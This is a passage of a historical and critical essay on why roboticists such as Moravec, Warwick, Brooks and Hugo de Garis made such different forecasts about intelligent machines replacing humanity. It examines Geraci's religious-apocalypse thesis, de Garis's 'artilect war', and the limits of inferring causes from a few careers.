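Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion at Manhattan College, looks for the cause in the surrounding culture. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010), he argues that Moravec and Kurzweil reject the God of Judaism and Christianity but repeat the structure of ancient writings about the end of the world, such as the Book of Revelation. The table shows the parallel, based on that article and Geraci and Robinson (2019), *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*.

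| | Ancient apocalypse | Moravec's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| What is wrong with the world | Evil makes good people suffer | Bodies make minds learn slowly and die |
| What ends it | God intervenes, soon | Technology advances, soon |
| What comes first | Jesus reigns on Earth for a thousand years | People enjoy a comfortable retirement on Earth |
| What comes last | A new and perfect kingdom | A universe of machine thought |
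| How people enter it | In glorified bodies | As minds copied into machines |

Moravec himself gave the comparison some support. He grew up Catholic, rebelled as a teenager and married a woman who became a biblical scholar. He told Platt that his atheism had softened, and that his ideas about resurrection were in some ways "not so different from those of early theologians".

Geraci also compares the West with Japan, where factories sometimes had Shinto priests perform rituals for newly installed robots. In Shinto, spiritual power can be present in manufactured objects as well as in trees and rocks. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have "the Buddha-nature within them", although he said no one could be sure they would ever be conscious. In this tradition people can welcome a robot without expecting it to replace or save them. The contrast is suggestive, but Japan differs from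 the United States in many other ways, including how its industries use robots.

Resemblance to a religious story does not show where a forecast came from. Moravec also had a graph of computing power and an argument about competition, and either could have led him to expect a rapid and complete change. The two stories also differ in places. God's judgement separates the good from the wicked, while Moravec's machines in space survive by being efficient and eat those that fall behind.

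Syed Mustafa Ali objects that Geraci misses the history and politics of race and colonialism, and Geraci and Robinson call this a powerful criticism. All three roboticists did invoke slavery when they imagined life with intelligent machines. Moravec defended keeping robots in "bondage", Warwick predicted that machines would enslave people, and Brooks worried that people would enslave machines.

A more serious problem with Geraci's thesis is that a shared culture cannot explain why the three roboticists disagreed. Warwick and Brooks also grew up in countries with a long Christian history, but neither promised anybody immortality in a computer. Geraci lists Warwick among the authors who support the movement, but notes that Warwick expected people to add computers to their brains instead of leaving their bodies. The thesis is most useful for explaining why readers found Moravec's story familiar.

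Geraci also argues that themes of salvation give popular science books "cultural authority", which then influences public debate and funding. His best example is a debate in Congress about research into nanotechnology, the engineering of very small structures. Congress invited Kurzweil, who predicted intelligent machines, to speak for the bill, and later doubled its spending in the area. The invitation does not prove that he changed any votes, and the money did not go to robotics in particular. Geraci himself writes that Western robotics research "does not and cannot depend" on religious promises.

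### Fear and fascination together

Geraci's earlier article, *Robots and the Sacred in Science and Science Fiction* (2007), is more helpful on why roboticists might react differently to the same machines. It starts from a claim by Anne Foerst, resident theologian at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory for much of the 1990s. She suggested that people who met Cog, the laboratory's humanoid robot, felt fear and fascination at the same time. In 1917 the German theologian Rudolf Otto had described the experience of God similarly, as terror at something wholly unlike us combined with attraction to the salvation it offers.

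Mary Gerhart and Allen Melvin Russell replied that Foerst had no evidence, and that nobody feels this way about R2-D2 in *Star Wars*. Geraci agreed about the lack of evidence and looked for some in films. In the *Terminator* series, for example, a machine of the kind sent to kill the hero later protects him. Films are good evidence of what audiences will pay to see but little evidence of what roboticists feel.

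### Hugo de Garis and the war over godlike machines

Hugo de Garis, for example, felt both. In the late 1990s he was working on an artificial brain for a robot kitten called Robokoneko. According to Berkeley Lab's *Robot To Demonstrate Evolvable Neural Network Hardware*, the brain was to have 40 million artificial neurons in up to 32,000 modules, and would control the kitten by radio. De Garis planned to evolve the modules on a special computer rather than design them by hand. The computer would produce many candidate circuits, test them, and make altered copies of the best.

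According to a biographical note from the Krasnow Institute, the machine could evolve one module in about a second. At that rate, all 32,000 would take around nine hours, but somebody still has to decide what each module should do and how it should connect to the others.

De Garis's forecasts went far beyond kittens. In *The Artilect War* (2001), he introduced the word "artilect", short for artificial intellect, for a machine of godlike intelligence. He later published a conference paper, also called *The Artilect War*, with a calculation of how powerful such a machine might be:

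- The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with about 10⁴ connections that signal up to 10 times a second, which makes 10¹⁶ operations per second.
- A handheld device that stores one bit on each atom could perform 10⁴⁰.
- An artilect the size of an asteroid could perform 10⁵², or 10³⁶ times as many as the brain.

These figures measure how fast a machine could switch bits, but a machine can do that very fast without being intelligent. De Garis accepted this and relied on neuroscience to discover how brains use their circuits.

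He expected humanity to split over whether to build artilects:

- **Cosmists** want to build them. They regard creating a higher form of being as humanity's destiny, and human concerns as tiny beside a universe of a trillion trillion stars.
- **Terrans** want to prevent them. An artilect might see people as pests, and the only way to remove that risk completely is never to build one.
- **Cyborgs** want to become artilects by adding components to their own brains.

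War follows because Terrans have to attack before artilects become strong enough to defend themselves. Cosmists can work this out and prepare, which makes the Terrans more anxious to attack. De Garis predicted billions of deaths, based on a graph that rises from the Napoleonic Wars through the two world wars to the artilect war. The graph doesn't support the number, because its last point is his own prediction.

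Brooks expected the merger of people and machines to end the conflict between them. Some Cyborgs similarly hope that if everyone becomes an artilect, there will be nothing to fight about. De Garis, however, thought Terrans would see little difference between an advanced cyborg and an artilect, and that seeing cyborgs in daily life would hasten the first attack.

Although de Garis considered this war likely, he went on building artificial brains. He wrote that the prospect of making something godlike filled him with "religious awe", and that he felt "schizophrenic" because he was also terrified of the consequences. He did not expect to live to see them. When he asked his audiences whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk of extermination, the vote usually fell between an even split and 60 to 40 either way. These audiences did not represent the public, but their votes suggest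 that his mixed feelings were not unusual among people who took the idea seriously.

De Garis's case shows that someone can fear intelligent machines and still welcome them, because a person can expect that the machines may harm people and still judge them worth having. Building them would also put everybody else at risk, which was the Terrans' main complaint about the Cosmists.

Warwick and Moravec look closer in this light. Warwick told Salon that he believed in "the doom and gloom", then added, "but that's evolution", and he kept building robots that learned. Moravec conceded that his safeguards were unstable and that humans would probably not last. The main question about Moravec is therefore why the loss of humanity in its present form mattered so little to him.

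De Garis is also a problem for the other explanations. Like Warwick, he attracted hundreds of media reports, but he used them to warn people about his own project. His awe fits Geraci's thesis better than anything Moravec said. But if the same religious pattern can produce predictions of both a painless handover and a war, it does not explain why Moravec was calm and de Garis was terrified.

### How typical these men were

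Other researchers treated de Garis as an outlier. Goertzel, in *Hugo de Garis*, calls him a "Visionary Pessimist" and reports that a colleague asked whether he was "truly insane or not". Knowledge (XXG)'s *Hugo de Garis*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, quotes the AI researcher Chris Malcolm, who dismissed the war de Garis predicted as "entertaining science fiction horror stories". It also quotes Warwick calling the scenario a "hellish nightmare" like those in films, though Warwick himself wrote a chapter about human labour camps.

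Moravec was unusual even in his own institute. When Geraci visited the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon, many people told him they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims. Many of the older staff knew Moravec and had read *Mind Children*, while quite a few graduate students knew such ideas from science fiction. Most roboticists there could apparently do their work without forming a view on succession.

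Geraci also surveyed robotics enthusiasts and found that 30 per cent had read at least one book of this kind. He recruited them partly through a hobbyists' website, so the figure does not describe professional roboticists. Reading a book also does not mean agreeing with it, as Weizenbaum's reaction to *Mind Children* shows. Geraci thought such belief was more common in artificial intelligence than in robotics. He cites the virtual-reality pioneer Jaron Lanier, who complained, from impression rather than a count, that such books were as common in computer science departments as pictures of the Rapture in evangelical bookshops.

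Most contributors to the 2008 special report in IEEE Spectrum, a small sample of expert opinion, were doubtful. According to Geraci, nearly all of them thought a computer would not equal the brain for centuries at least. He seems to have overstated their scepticism, since Brooks wrote in that report only that he did not expect human-level machines before 2030.

The other roboticists on the Discover panel had more immediate concerns:

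- Robin Murphy, who builds rescue robots, rejected a question about what robots could do that people and dogs could not. She wanted robots to extend human abilities, not to replace anyone. Her robots had been to 11 disasters without finding a survivor.
- Red Whittaker, who worked at Carnegie Mellon like Moravec, said of robots taking human jobs that there was no "plot afoot". Manufacturers add automatic features to tractors and trucks one at a time because they improve productivity.
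- Javier Movellan, who studied robots with small children, expected intelligent systems to change what people mean by the word "human".

Whittaker, like Brooks, thought that the distinction between people and robots would one day blur. But nobody on the panel predicted that robots would rule or inherit the Earth, and the moderator did not ask about it. The four panelists are also a poor sample, because a magazine chose them for a public event. No one seems to have asked a representative group of professional roboticists in the 1990s what they thought would follow humanity, so the share who agreed with Moravec, Warwick or Brooks is unknown.

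### Inferring causes from a few careers

With so few people, some explanation will nearly always seem to fit. Suppose a researcher lists ten yes-or-no facts about Warwick, Moravec and Brooks, such as whether each had siblings or owned a motorbike, and each fact is as random as a coin toss. The chance that Warwick differs from both of the others is one in four for any one fact, but about 94 per cent (1 − 0.75¹⁰) for at least one of the ten. A biographer could then present that chance difference as the reason he was afraid.

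Adding a fourth person helps only a little. If a fact must also put de Garis on Warwick's side, the chance that any one fact matches falls to one in eight, but the chance of finding at least one match among ten is still about 74 per cent. There are also far more than ten facts about a person's life.

These men are also not a random selection of roboticists, since their dramatic forecasts made them well known. Most of what they said about their own motives comes from interviews they gave after becoming well known. The comparison omits roboticists with similar childhoods, training and funding who never wrote about the end of humanity.

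Changes within one life are more informative, because much about the person stays the same. Between 1995 and 1999 Warwick went from calling a takeover possible, to writing as though it were certain, to recommending implants as the way to avoid it. His childhood, training and department stayed the same, so none of them alone can explain the changes. During those years he published a book, began appearing regularly in newspapers and had a chip implanted in his arm. Any of these could have changed his mind, and so could further thought about the arguments.
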